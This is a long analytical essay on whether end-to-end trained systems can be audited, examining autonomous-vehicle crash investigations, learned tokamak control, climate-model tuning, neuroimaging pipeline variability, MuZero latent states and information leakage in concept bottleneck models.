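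The braking rules made things worse, and the logged figures are enough to estimate by how much. Uber limited braking to 7 m/s² and let it build up by no more than 5 m/s² each second. If the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, it would have slowed by about ½ × 5 × 1.2² = 3.6 m/s, or 8 mph, and still hit her at about 35 mph. Discarding positions did far more harm, because it used up the preceding four seconds, when gentle braking would have been enough.

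Uber could repair each fault where it arose. The new software kept an object's history when its classification changed, allowed for jaywalking, and braked hard even when it could only soften a collision. When Uber simulated the crash with this software, the system recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped the car in time. Uber ran this test itself, on the case it had just repaired, so the result is weak evidence about other crashes. Volvo, which built the car, simulated the crash with its own emergency braking system, which Uber had switched off. That system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three, though Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

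The reconstruction has limits. The NTSB could check the logged speeds against data from Volvo's separate control modules, but it relied on Uber's data for the classifications. The log also doesn't show why the classification kept changing. An investigator can trace the error to the classification stage, but would have to examine the classifier's internals to look for the cause.

The system could be checked, but that did not prevent the crash. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. A log of any such encounter could have exposed the missing goal. The NTSB named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor.

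### From camera to trajectory

An end-to-end driving network turns sensor readings into a planned trajectory, a list of positions for the car over the next few seconds. Developers often train such networks on recorded human driving, penalizing the distance between the planned trajectory and the one the human drove. Early designs often had no other training objective. *Fully Unified Motion Planning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes these designs as hard to interpret and hard to train, because no separate task, such as detecting objects or drawing a map, guided the inner layers.

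Researchers then put those tasks back inside the network. The best-known result, UniAD (2023), has modules for detection, tracking, mapping, prediction and planning. *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) explains that queries connect the modules. A query is a list of learned numbers that may represent one car, for example. A module can decode its queries into boxes or paths that people can look at, but later modules receive the queries themselves. The modules are trained together, with the final plan as the target.

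The case for this design is that errors accumulate when each stage works from the previous stage's finished output. *ProDrive* (2026) credits UniAD with showing that joint training significantly reduces this accumulation. However, UniAD's developers tested it only in open loop, comparing its planned trajectories with recorded driving without letting it steer. This cannot show how the system performs once its own small errors affect the car's path.

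UniAD is now mostly a reference point. *Unifying Language-Action Understanding and Generation for Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists many successors. VAD is faster because it represents the road as lines and outlines instead of dense grids. SparseDrive keeps a compact representation for each object, and DiffusionDrive generates several possible trajectories by refining rough ones.

PARA-Drive is the more important change for auditing. It runs perception, prediction and planning in parallel, which makes it nearly three times as fast. But because the planner runs at the same time as perception, it can't use a finished list of objects. The list becomes a by-product of the shared computation, and correcting an entry in it would not change the plan.

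Tesla moved its driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), to an end-to-end network with version 12 in early 2024. The driver still has to supervise it. Industry and academia influence each other, since UniAD's design drew on an earlier Tesla network that predicted which parts of the surrounding space were occupied.

### What could an investigator reconstruct?

Suppose the Tempe car had run a single end-to-end network and stored all its sensor data. Investigators could replay the data through the same network to reproduce the planned trajectory at every moment. They would see that the car planned to drive straight on while a woman walked into the lane, but they couldn't tell from the trajectory whether the network had failed to register her, treated her as stationary, or predicted that she would stop.

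Engineers can also use replay to test a repaired version, but only until it acts differently from the original. If it brakes where the original didn't, the recording no longer shows what the car's sensors would have picked up, so the engineers need a simulator from then on. The same limit applies to staged systems.

Changing the input is more informative. An engineer could paint a crosswalk into the Tempe recording and check whether the plan now avoids the woman. If it does, the missing crosswalk mattered, and the engineer has found something like Uber's missing jaywalking goal without reading any code. The discarding of the tracking history would be harder to find this way, because it depended on a change of classification inside the system, which no edit to the picture directly controls. Edited recordings may also differ from a network's training data, so some of the change in the plan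 could be a reaction to the editing, much as AIFS reacted to analyses unlike those it was trained on.

With a system like UniAD, the investigator could display the detected objects and their predicted paths, and rebuild much of the Tempe table. This would be a great help if the pedestrian was missing. If she was in the right place, the investigator would still need separate tests to find out whether the planner had used that information.

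Some newer systems also produce text. *ALN-P3* (2025) describes a method for aligning language with perception, prediction and planning. An explanation such as "slowing for the cyclist" is easy to read, and an investigator can test it by erasing the cyclist from the recording and checking whether the car still slows down. Until someone does that, the explanation is just another output of the network and may not describe how the network produced the others.

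### How regulators test driving systems

A behavioural test checks what the vehicle does in traffic, whatever happens inside it, while a component test checks one function, such as whether the system detects that glare has blinded a camera. Current US investigations include both, but the new international rules rely mainly on behavioural tests and the manufacturer's own safety work.

The clearest component test concerns Tesla, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, has been investigating over nine crashes in poor visibility, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) focuses on a function that should detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the function failed to detect common conditions such as glare, or alerted the driver only immediately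 before impact. In March 2026, the agency upgraded the investigation, which covers about 2.4 million vehicles.

Like Uber, Tesla did a what-if analysis, and it concluded that an updated version of the function might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA could not say when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it. Tesla also described gaps in its data and labelling that prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes these gaps may have led to under-reporting.

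In further crashes disclosed in Tesla's responses, FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla evidently had some record of which vehicles the system had detected, since it could identify these failures of perception. It is less clear that this will be possible for all versions of FSD. The fatal crash happened in November 2023, before the general release of version 12, and the summary doesn't break down the other crashes by software version.

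In October 2025, NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) opened a second investigation, covering about 2.9 million Teslas, after reports that cars had driven through red lights and broken other traffic laws. Carrier Management (2025) counted 58 reports at that point, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. NHTSA told Tesla in *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) that it would assess whether FSD can "accurately detect and appropriately respond to" signals, signs and lane markings.

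That wording fits a staged system, where detecting a red light and responding to it are separate jobs. An end-to-end network may not separate them. Engineers could still replay the approach to the junction and turn the light green in the video. If the planned trajectory doesn't change, the light's colour had no influence on it. If the plan for the red light is slower but still crosses the junction, the colour had some influence, but not enough to stop the car. The result is useful, but it doesn't identify a module that someone could repair.

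For now, NHTSA depends on the manufacturer for much of this analysis. Asianet Newsable's *Tesla faces tough questions from US regulator as FSD probe widens* reports that the agency asked Tesla what it thinks caused the incidents. NHTSA also opened an audit because Tesla had submitted numerous crash reports several months or more after the crashes, according to the agency's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025).

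International rules for cars that drive themselves without supervision are close to taking effect after a UN forum on vehicle regulation approved them in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One of the two texts, draft Regulation No. 185, becomes binding on participating countries unless more than a fifth of them object within six months of 30 July 2026, according to the United Nations' notification (2026). Individual countries can also opt out.

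The standard is behavioural. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, a system must be free of unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent and careful human. Manufacturers have to test in simulation, on tracks and on roads. They also need a safety management system, which is open to audit, and a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. A co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely more on this safety work and on monitoring cars in service than on strict test methods with pass marks, according to session notes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*.

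European rules similarly leave the design open. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* sets the approval procedure for fully automated vehicles, and the EU published an amended version in March 2026. Systems that assist a driver, who remains responsible, fall under a separate United Nations regulation whose requirements are explicitly technology-neutral. According to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation*, Tesla submitted FSD to the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, whose decision could influence approval elsewhere in Europe.

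A technology-neutral rule can hardly require a list of detected objects, since some designs don't have one. This is sensible for a regulator that wants safe cars of any design, but it means safety has to be shown largely through tests of behaviour. If competent drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a fleet must drive about 300 million miles without one to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. Strictly, a new version of the network would have to repeat those miles. If the system has separable components, a manufacturer can retest the part it changed and then check that the rest still works with it. A manufacturer using a single network has to rely more on simulation, which is presumably why the UN rules also require evidence that the simulations are credible.

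### One network for 19 coils

Controlling a fusion experiment raises the same problem, but the investigator can get more help from physics. A tokamak is a ring-shaped chamber that uses magnetic fields to confine a plasma, which is a very hot, electrically charged gas. Coils around the chamber hold the plasma in position and shape it. They have to react quickly because a tall, narrow plasma can become unstable and move towards the wall within milliseconds.

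No sensor measures the plasma's shape directly, so conventional control includes equilibrium reconstruction, which infers the shape from magnetic readings around the chamber. Among patterns of electric current whose magnetic force balances the plasma's pressure, the software looks for the one whose predicted readings best match the actual readings. It does this by minimising ‖y − H(j)‖², where j is the current pattern, y the actual readings and H the forward model that predicts readings from j. The result includes the plasma's boundary, in centimetres, and a residual for every sensor. One controller uses the boundary to correct the shape, while others handle the plasma's position and total current.

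DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne replaced this arrangement with a single network on a tokamak called TCV (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, 2022). The network receives 34 measurements of magnetic flux, 38 of the local magnetic field, the coil currents and the targets. It outputs a voltage for each of 19 coils ten thousand times a second. It learned by trial and error in a simulator, where a reward measured how well the plasma met the targets.

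The control loop no longer included a live estimate of the plasma's shape. During training, the simulator calculated the shape at every step, so the reward could depend on it. On the real machine, the network received only the magnetic and current readings.

After each experiment, the researchers could still reconstruct the plasma's shape by running a program called LIUQE on the stored readings. They compared the reconstructed boundary with the target. In the main test, the error averaged 0.75 cm, well within their aim of 2 cm. LIUQE's boundary typically agrees with the one visible in camera images to about 1 cm, so differences much smaller than that mean little. LIUQE and the network both work from magnetic readings, so a faulty sensor could cause errors in both. The camera images are a more independent check.

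This after-the-fact check is much stronger than any available for GraphDOP's latent state. The force balance holds whichever controller set the voltages, so the reconstruction still works after it is removed from the control loop. But because the TCV network leaves no live estimate, researchers can no longer tell whether an error came from estimating the plasma's state or from responding to it. In a conventional system, if the plasma ended up 3 cm too wide, an engineer could compare the live estimate with the later reconstruction. If the two agreed, the controller responded badly to a correct estimate, and if they differed, the live estimate was wrong.

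Conventional controllers need substantial redesign whenever researchers want a new plasma shape, whereas the DeepMind team mostly changed the reward. They produced several shapes of scientific interest and kept two separate plasmas in the chamber at once. The network also found solutions nobody had specified. For example, when the targets covered only position and current, it made the plasma rounder, which eliminated the vertical instability. The researchers could see from the reconstruction what the controller had done, even though they couldn't follow its calculation.

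### The shape estimate returns as a side output

*Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023), from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center, later reported up to 65% better shape accuracy in simulation, and new experiments on TCV. Learned control has since been applied to other machines, including EXL-50U in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026).

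The most informative follow-up took place on DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. In *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning*, Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) also removed the live reconstruction from the control loop. In one early experiment, their network kept the centre of the plasma on target, but the plasma's outer boundary moved significantly closer to the wall. They traced this to a higher plasma pressure than in the reference case, combined with coil currents that were 15% lower in total. They couldn't adjust a pressure correction inside the network, so they changed how the simulator treated pressure and trained new networks. One of these kept the average shape error below 1.2 cm in most of its experiments.

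Some of the same researchers then brought back a shape estimate as a side output of a new DIII-D controller (Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues, 2026, *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*). This output uses the network's last inner layer to estimate how far eight points on the boundary are from their targets, which people can check. The coil commands don't pass through it, but training for it shaped the layer that produces them. In simulation, controllers trained without the side output had a shape error of 4.8 cm instead of 4.0 cm and lost control early more often.

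On past DIII-D experiments, the side output agreed with EFIT, the standard reconstruction program there, to within 1.2 to 1.4 cm on average. Sorokin and colleagues also used it to identify the most important sensors, which lie near the eight boundary points and the inner wall, where one would expect the most information about the plasma's position.

The new controller's main advantage is that it tolerates missing sensors. The researchers trained it with random sensors switched off, and in simulation it still worked with 33 of 114 disabled, as they were on DIII-D during the experiments. The conventional controller was more accurate when the researchers compared the two in a second simulator. For one target, its average shape error was 1.9 cm, compared with 4.5 cm for the network.

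On the real machine, the network also made an error that neither simulator had predicted. In one experiment, the X-point, where the boundary crosses itself near the bottom of the plasma, was 6.9 cm from its target, compared with 2.8 cm in the second simulator. Sorokin and colleagues suggest that DIII-D's magnetic sensors may have a constant offset, which engineers had calibrated EFIT to absorb. If so, the old pipeline contained two errors that cancelled each other out, and removing the reconstruction from the loop left the sensor offset uncorrected.

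The side output could help test this explanation, because the X-point is one of its eight points. If it showed the X-point on target while EFIT showed it 7 cm away, the network's estimate of the shape was wrong. If both showed the same error, the network had probably detected the error but failed to correct it. The average agreement of 1.2 to 1.4 cm can't distinguish these cases, because a 7 cm error at one point adds only 0.9 cm to an average over eight.

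## How checkable were staged pipelines in practice?

Engineers may have calibrated the reconstruction program on DIII-D to absorb a sensor offset. Such adjustments are common in staged pipelines. They are a reason to doubt that end-to-end training reduces auditability much, since the checks it removes may not have worked or may never have been carried out.

### Climate models tuned as a whole

The philosophers Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg argued in 2010 that it is extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to test each sub-model of a climate model separately and trace any error in the simulated climate to one of them, although the model's design suggests that scientists could. A climate model calculates the large-scale motion of air and water from physical laws. Clouds and turbulence are too small for its grid, so sub-models called parameterizations estimate their overall effect.

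Lenhard and Winsberg argue for a form of confirmation holism about climate models, meaning that evidence bears on a model as a whole and can't confirm or refute one part of it. O'Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, sets out their reasons before criticising them. The sub-models exchange values throughout a run, so the simulated climate comes from their interaction rather than from a sum of separate results. Programmers also add kludges, clumsy fixes that make the whole model work at the time but may have no other justification. Later code depends on these kludges, which makes them hard to remove.

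*Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity* (Lenhard, 2016) explains how tuning makes this worse. Modellers can't follow individual water molecules into the air, so they use a parameter, a number that controls how much moisture the air takes up. They judge its value by the behaviour of the whole model, such as cloud cover over the tropics, while holding the other parameters fixed. Every model has bugs and gaps, so a value that improves the overall result may do so by offsetting an error elsewhere. A cloud scheme typically has more than two dozen parameters, most of them without a clear physical meaning. A new, better-founded scheme then has to compete with one already carefully tuned to the rest of the model. This process is very close to end-to-end training, apart from the speed and the number of parameters.

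Lenhard and Winsberg also drew practical evidence from the Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project (AMIP), which began in 1989. In it, 31 groups ran their models with the same observed sea temperatures and sea ice, partly to trace differences between the results to particular sub-models. The organisers later conceded that they had found errors they couldn't explain, and the plans for a later comparison hardly mentioned this aim. The difficulty persists, and *Fixing High-ECS Models* (2022) calls it no easy task to understand why several recent models give a warming from doubled carbon dioxide that lies outside the consensus range.

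O'Loughlin replies that climate scientists do trace errors. When scientists at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research fed new emissions data into their model, its surface became too warm. They ran it nearly 300 times in different configurations and found that the main cause was the way the model produces clouds, which depends on particles in the air. In 1995, Gleckler and colleagues found that some of 15 models wrongly implied a northward flow of ocean heat in much of the Southern Hemisphere. They suspected the clouds and compared their effect on radiation in the models with observations. When they redid the calculation with the observed effect, the implied heat flow was in the right direction.

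Lenhard and Winsberg could answer that neither case shows how much of the error came from the clouds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new cloud scheme alone doesn't change a model's temperature, a new aerosol scheme alone warms it by 1 degree, and the two together warm it by 3 degrees. The cloud scheme then accounts for none of the warming if it is added first, but 2 degrees if it is added second. No experiment can determine which share is right, because part of the warming comes from the combination. O'Loughlin objects that a standard this strict would rule out every diagnosis in advance. The standard is also stricter than repair requires, since a modeller can see from the same runs that taking out the aerosol scheme removes all 3 degrees.

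O'Loughlin suspects that the comparison itself caused much of the trouble in AMIP. The models differed in many ways at once, and few outside each group knew how it had tuned its model. This is a better defence of the modellers than of auditability, because the scientists who needed nearly 300 runs were working on their own model. Outsiders comparing 31 models could not do the same, although Gleckler and colleagues made good progress using model output and observations.

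### How far the argument carries

Lenhard thinks the problem affects simulation in general. Density functional theory, which supplies the energies that chemists train their networks on, became accurate enough for chemistry only when its formulas contained many adjusted parameters. Chemists now find it hard to reconstruct why those formulas work so well. He also describes engineers who simulated an absorption column, a large steel vessel used in chemical plants, partly with proprietary software. They couldn't see its code and knew it was poor, so they modified their own code until the whole simulation behaved as expected in known cases.

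The argument is weaker for other pipelines, because it depends on people adjusting one stage to improve the overall result. Physics fixes the Fourier transform in MRI, and nobody adjusts it to improve the diagnoses. A weather model contains parameterizations like those of a climate model, so the argument applies within the forecasting stage. But forecasters can still compare the analysis with balloon measurements, however the model was tuned.

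Fault localisation therefore suffers more than comparison. After years of tuning, scientists may not know which sub-model is wrong, but Gleckler and colleagues could still see that the simulated clouds were wrong. Lenhard himself accepts that holism is a matter of degree.

### Seventy teams and one set of brain scans

A pipeline can also be open at every stage and still give an answer that depends on who ran it. *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020) measured this in functional MRI, which uses changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. The organisers gave 70 teams the same scans of 108 people making decisions about risky gains and losses. All but one team had already published work using this kind of scan. The teams had up to 100 days to test nine hypotheses, each relating activity in a particular brain region to a particular feature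 of the task. The organisers asked them to work as they usually would and to answer yes or no for each hypothesis.

No two teams used the same pipeline. For one hypothesis, 84.3% of the teams reported a significant effect, and for three others only 5.7% did. For the remaining five, the share was between 21.4% and 37.1%. On average, 20% of the teams disagreed with the majority, out of a possible maximum of 50%. At least four pipelines supported each hypothesis, so someone who reads a single published result can't tell whether another competent team would have found the opposite.

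Researchers in the field underestimated the problem. The organisers ran betting markets on the share of teams that would report an effect. Averaged over the nine hypotheses, people who had analysed the data themselves predicted 60%, and other researchers predicted 69%. For eight of the nine hypotheses, the actual share was 37% or less.

The teams also had to submit a map of the effect's strength at each point across the whole brain, with no cut-off for significance. These maps agreed more than the verdicts did. For each hypothesis, a large group of teams had similar maps, yet some teams within that group gave opposite answers. The combined maps supported four of the hypotheses, whereas a majority vote would have supported only one. But the verdicts still varied about as much when the organisers applied one cut-off and one definition of each brain region to all the maps, so the disagreement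 didn't come only from the last step.

The maps also exposed mistakes. For two of the hypotheses, seven teams had maps that ran opposite to those of the main group. Four of these teams had used a statistical model that didn't properly separate the effect of the size of a gain from the brain's general response to the task. Two others had included variables that overlapped with the gain, and the seventh had not supplied enough detail to identify the cause. Their yes-or-no answers would not have revealed the problem, because most teams without it also answered no.

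### A quarter of a million EEG pipelines

Zhan and colleagues used a computer to vary the pipeline for analysing EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. They took 864 ways of preparing the signal from the literature, which differed in steps such as filtering and noise removal. Combining these with 284 ways of calculating how strongly the signals at two electrodes are linked gave 245,376 pipelines. They ran each one on two independent datasets to test whether the difference between the left and right halves of the brain changes in people with major depression. Many pipelines found a significant effect in at least one dataset, but only one found a significant effect in both that was consistent between them.

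Zhan and colleagues weren't trying to establish a sign of depression, and their audit can't distinguish poor pipelines from an absent effect or from differences between the two groups of patients. If depression has no stable effect on this measure, a good pipeline should fail the test. Testing pipelines on simulated data with a known answer, as the 70-team study recommends, would help to tell these explanations apart. The audit does show that a significant result from one pipeline and one dataset is weak evidence. The choice of tools doesn't always matter so much. *Successful reproduction of a large EEG study across software packages* describes a result that held when the software was changed.

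Both studies are evidence against the idea that an open pipeline yields one answer that anyone can check, but researchers could carry them out only because the stages were open. Zhan and colleagues could change a filter and keep everything else the same, and researchers found the seven reversed maps because the teams had to submit an intermediate result. Researchers are still using the teams' maps, and *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* reanalyses those from 55 of the teams. Germani, Fromont and colleagues (2025) have published maps from 24 pipelines run on data from 1,080 people in *HCP Multi-Pipeline*, to help find the root causes of the variation, which they call an open question.

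If the 70 teams had each trained a network to go straight from raw scans to a yes or no, their answers might have varied just as much, and the organisers would have had no maps to compare. The teams would also still have made many choices in building the networks. Andrews (2025) argues in *The Immortal Science of ML* that machine learning always relies on assumptions, which enter when people frame the problem, select the data, and design, train and evaluate the model.

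### A check that engineers skipped

A stage that can be inspected is of little use if nobody inspects it. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) recounts the loss of the European rocket Ariane 5 in 1996. About 37 seconds after launch, the rocket veered off course, began to break up under the strain and destroyed itself. Its navigation software had tried to store the horizontal velocity as a 16-bit integer, but the value exceeded the maximum of 32,767. The engineers had reused the module from Ariane 4 without adequately checking that it suited the new rocket's flight.

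The velocity was an ordinary intermediate quantity with a known upper limit. Comparing that limit with the planned trajectory would probably have revealed the fault before launch.

### Trust based on a track record

Perhaps a record of good results is a better basis for trust than checks that are ambiguous or that people skip. In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) defend such a view of computer simulations, called computational reliabilism. They adapt the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. In Goldman's example, a good espresso makes another good one more likely if it came from a reliable machine, but not if an unreliable machine made it by luck. On this view, researchers may believe a simulation that gives trustworthy results most of the time, even if no human could follow all its steps.

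Durán and Formanek name four sources of reliability for simulations. The first, verification and validation, tests whether a program solves its equations correctly and whether the results match measurements. The second, robustness analysis, checks whether models with different structures agree. The other two are the history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge, though they consider expert knowledge rather weak on its own. Researchers also need reasons to rely on each source, and Durán and Formanek admit they can't say where this chain of reasons ends. Durán has since extended the account from simulations to algorithms in general.

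This is a weaker reason to ignore the inside of a model than it first appears. Verification checks a program against written equations, and a forecasting network trained on observations has no such equations for the weather. Its users have to rely more on the other evidence, above all on whether its past forecasts were right.

Humphreys objects that a good average can hide rare but very serious errors. Durán illustrates the objection with a face-recognition program that has an excellent record and then places one innocent person at a crime scene. The error barely changes the success rate, but Humphreys thinks it can justify no longer calling the program reliable. Durán replies that such errors happen when one of the supports for reliability was inadequate, incorrect or missing, so people can set conditions for suspending or revising their trust. For Ariane 5, he points out that formal verification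 of the module would have caught the fault. This is a fair defence of reliabilism, but it doesn't support doing without stages, because the missing check was an inspection of a stage.

Other critics question whether people are entitled to rely on such systems. Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, argues that opaque AI doesn't fit the widely accepted account of how scientists trust one another. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* holds that people responsible for a system can't just assume its results are correct, because an error could have serious moral and legal consequences.

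### How soon the truth arrives

A track record is useful only if new cases resemble the old ones. The Ariane software had worked on every Ariane 4 flight, but this was little evidence that it would work on a rocket that flew differently. Someone also has to check whether each past result was right, and the time this takes varies greatly.

If users will accept one serious error in 10,000 cases, they need about 30,000 checked cases without such an error, by the same arithmetic as for crash-free miles. A weather service with 1,000 stations collects that many daily comparisons in a month, but nearby stations share their weather, so the comparisons count for less than 30,000 independent ones. A hospital that confirms ten diagnoses a day would need more than eight years, and its software would probably change in the meantime. The observations needed to check a climate projection for 2100 will come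 too late to be useful.

Outcome testing works well for everyday weather forecasts and for the shape of a plasma, which researchers can reconstruct after each experiment. It works poorly for fatal car crashes, which are rare, and for disease that a screening test misses, because doctors normally don't follow up patients who test negative. It also works poorly for record storms. Forecasters score their models daily, but scores from thousands of ordinary days reveal little about how well the models predict such storms.

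Intermediate quantities are most valuable in these harder cases, because people can often check them sooner than the final result. For example, satellites already measure how much sunlight clouds reflect, though nobody can yet measure the temperature in 2100. Lenhard and Winsberg's argument limits what such a check can prove, since modellers may have tuned the model's clouds to match today's observations. A match is then poor evidence that the model will simulate clouds correctly in a warmer climate, but a mismatch still reveals a fault decades before the projection can be tested.

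## Do quantities read out of a jointly trained network mean what their names say?

Checking an intermediate quantity early helps only if the quantity is accurately named. In a staged pipeline, a number called "temperature" represents temperature because it was calibrated against real temperatures. In a jointly trained network, such a number can come from three sources, and what we can conclude from it depends on the source.

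Sometimes the next stage of a network has to use the number read out of the previous stage, as Aardvark's later stages do with the encoder's estimate of the atmosphere. The final output then depends on that number, but the number may carry more information than its name suggests.

Other networks produce the quantity as a side output, as the newer DIII-D controller does with its boundary estimate. If the estimate is accurate, the latent state contains enough information to calculate it, but the coil commands could still depend on something else.

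Researchers can also train a probe, a small model that predicts a known quantity from the latent state of a trained network. A linear probe is a weighted sum, s = Wh + b, where h is the latent state and W and b are fitted. An accurate probe shows that the information is accessible in the latent state, although a more flexible probe may do much of the calculation itself. Several quantities can often be decoded from the same latent state, and a probe can't show which of them the network uses.

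### MuZero's dynamics network

MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, reached expert level at Go, chess and shogi without built-in rules or records of human games. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) describes its parts. A representation network turns the current position into a latent state. A dynamics network takes a latent state and a move, and predicts the next latent state and the reward. A prediction network takes a latent state and estimates how well the game will go and which moves are promising. To choose a move, MuZero uses the dynamics network to simulate sequences of moves.

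MuZero's training only requires the predicted rewards, values and moves to match real games. It does not require the state after three imagined moves to represent the board after three real moves, although the name "dynamics network" suggests that the state does. If two positions are equally lost and call for the same moves, the network can give both the same latent state, and no probe of that state could then tell them apart. The research organisation Ought concludes that MuZero's networks need not capture interpretable states.

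*Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021) compared the latent states that MuZero computed from real observations with those its dynamics network predicted for the same moments. The two sets lay in completely different regions of the latent space, and the training loss had no term penalizing the distance between them.

*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) added such terms, training MuZero to reconstruct observations and to keep the two kinds of state consistent. The dynamics network still became less accurate over longer simulations, but the program played well because planning corrected the errors. Good play is therefore weak evidence that the simulated positions are right. These results come from a MuZero trained to be readable, so they may not hold for the original.

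### Concepts that carry extra information

A concept bottleneck model is designed to guarantee the meaning of its intermediate quantities. One part of the network predicts named concepts from the input, such as whether a knee X-ray shows bone spurs. A second part predicts the final answer, such as the severity of arthritis, from those concepts alone. A doctor who sees a wrong concept prediction can correct it, and the final answer should improve.

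Most of these models pass on a number between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no, so the number can carry information beyond the concept it is named for, a weakness called leakage. Suppose a network predicts rain through the single concept "cloud present", every image in the data contains cloud, and it rains on half the days. The first part of the network outputs 0.9 before rain and 0.7 before dry weather. Both round to "yes", so the concept is correct every time. The true concept is no help in predicting rain, because it is always "yes", yet the second part can forecast perfectly by predicting rain whenever the number is above 0.8.

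If a meteorologist sees thick cloud on a dry day and corrects 0.7 to 1, the model will forecast rain.

Joint training encourages this leakage. It minimises λ × (concept error) + (final error), where λ sets how much the concept error counts. A common measure of error is −ln p, where p is the probability given to the right answer. The concept error averages 0.23 with outputs of 0.9 and 0.7, compared with 0.11 if the network always outputs 0.9. Leakage adds about 0.13 to the concept error, but it cuts the error of the rain forecast from 0.69, the value for a coin flip, to almost zero. If λ were raised to 10, this particular code would increase the total being minimised. Outputs of 0.90 and 0.89 would carry the same information while adding less than a twentieth as much concept error.

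Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found leakage by training models with too few concepts. Each model graded arthritis from knee X-rays using one concept instead of the usual ten. Predicting the grade from the true value of a single concept gave errors of 0.59 to 0.80 grades, depending on the concept. The jointly trained one-concept models had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, close to the 0.42 that joint training achieved with all ten concepts. The single number must have carried much more information than the concept it was named after.

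Even when two networks are trained separately, the first one's outputs can still carry information that their names don't describe. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues trained a network to judge whether a handwritten digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5. They then trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only those two outputs. The second network's data contained no 4s or 5s, so the correct answer to both questions was always no, and accuracy should have been 50%. It was 69%, because the first network's outputs were probabilities that varied with how much each digit resembled a 4 or a 5, and the second network could use that variation to help tell odd from even.

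In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the correct answer was yes if at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the model had concepts for only two of them. When those two have opposite signs, the answer depends on the third, so the best possible AUC from the true values of the two concepts is 0.875. The jointly trained model reached 0.999 by passing information about the third number through the two concepts.

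An auditor who checks only ordinary accuracy scores can miss leakage completely. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) compared two models that both scored 100% on the concepts and on the final task, which used images of simple 3D shapes. They then replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones. One model did as well as a second stage trained on true concepts, while the other was 67 percentage points less accurate than that.

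### Attempts to stop leakage

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage as the extra information a predicted concept gives about the final answer, compared with the true concept:

leakage = (I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)) / H(y)

Here I is the information that one quantity gives about another, ĉ is the predicted concept, c is the true concept, y is the answer, and H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer. In the rain example, ĉ gives 1 bit about rain, c gives 0, and H(y) is 1 bit, so the leakage is 1, the maximum. Raising λ reduced leakage, but it levelled off above zero, and models with λ above about 10 often learned the final task poorly.

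The more reliable remedy is to round each concept to yes or no and train the second stage separately on true concepts. That stage is never trained on values like 0.9 or 0.7, so it can't learn to use the difference between them. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) found that rounding brought accuracy back to about 50% on data where the concepts carried no information about the answer. Mahinpei and colleagues warn that rounding alone may not be enough, because even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together encode a lot about the input. Ten of them can distinguish up to 1,024 cases.

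The accuracy lost by separate training depends on the concepts. With all ten concepts, Margeloiu and colleagues' separately trained knee models had an error of 0.44, compared with 0.42 for joint training. With only one concept, the error of the separately trained models rose to between 0.58 and 0.79. Leakage can therefore be a useful sign that the list of concepts is incomplete, and Mahinpei and colleagues suggest using it to find missing ones.

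*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) treats rounding as an ad hoc way to pursue a more general aim, which is to keep all the information about a concept and nothing else. Concept embedding models instead give each concept a list of numbers. They are often more accurate, but Parisini and colleagues found that their design makes them leak. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one had a leakage score of 0.098, compared with 0.052 for an ordinary bottleneck.

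A third design in that comparison scored only 0.002 because it predicts the answer from the image, leaving its concepts as clean side outputs that the prediction doesn't use. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) counts such a route around the concepts as leakage too. That seems right for an auditor, who wants to know whether the concepts explain the answer.

### Looking for gravity in an orbit predictor

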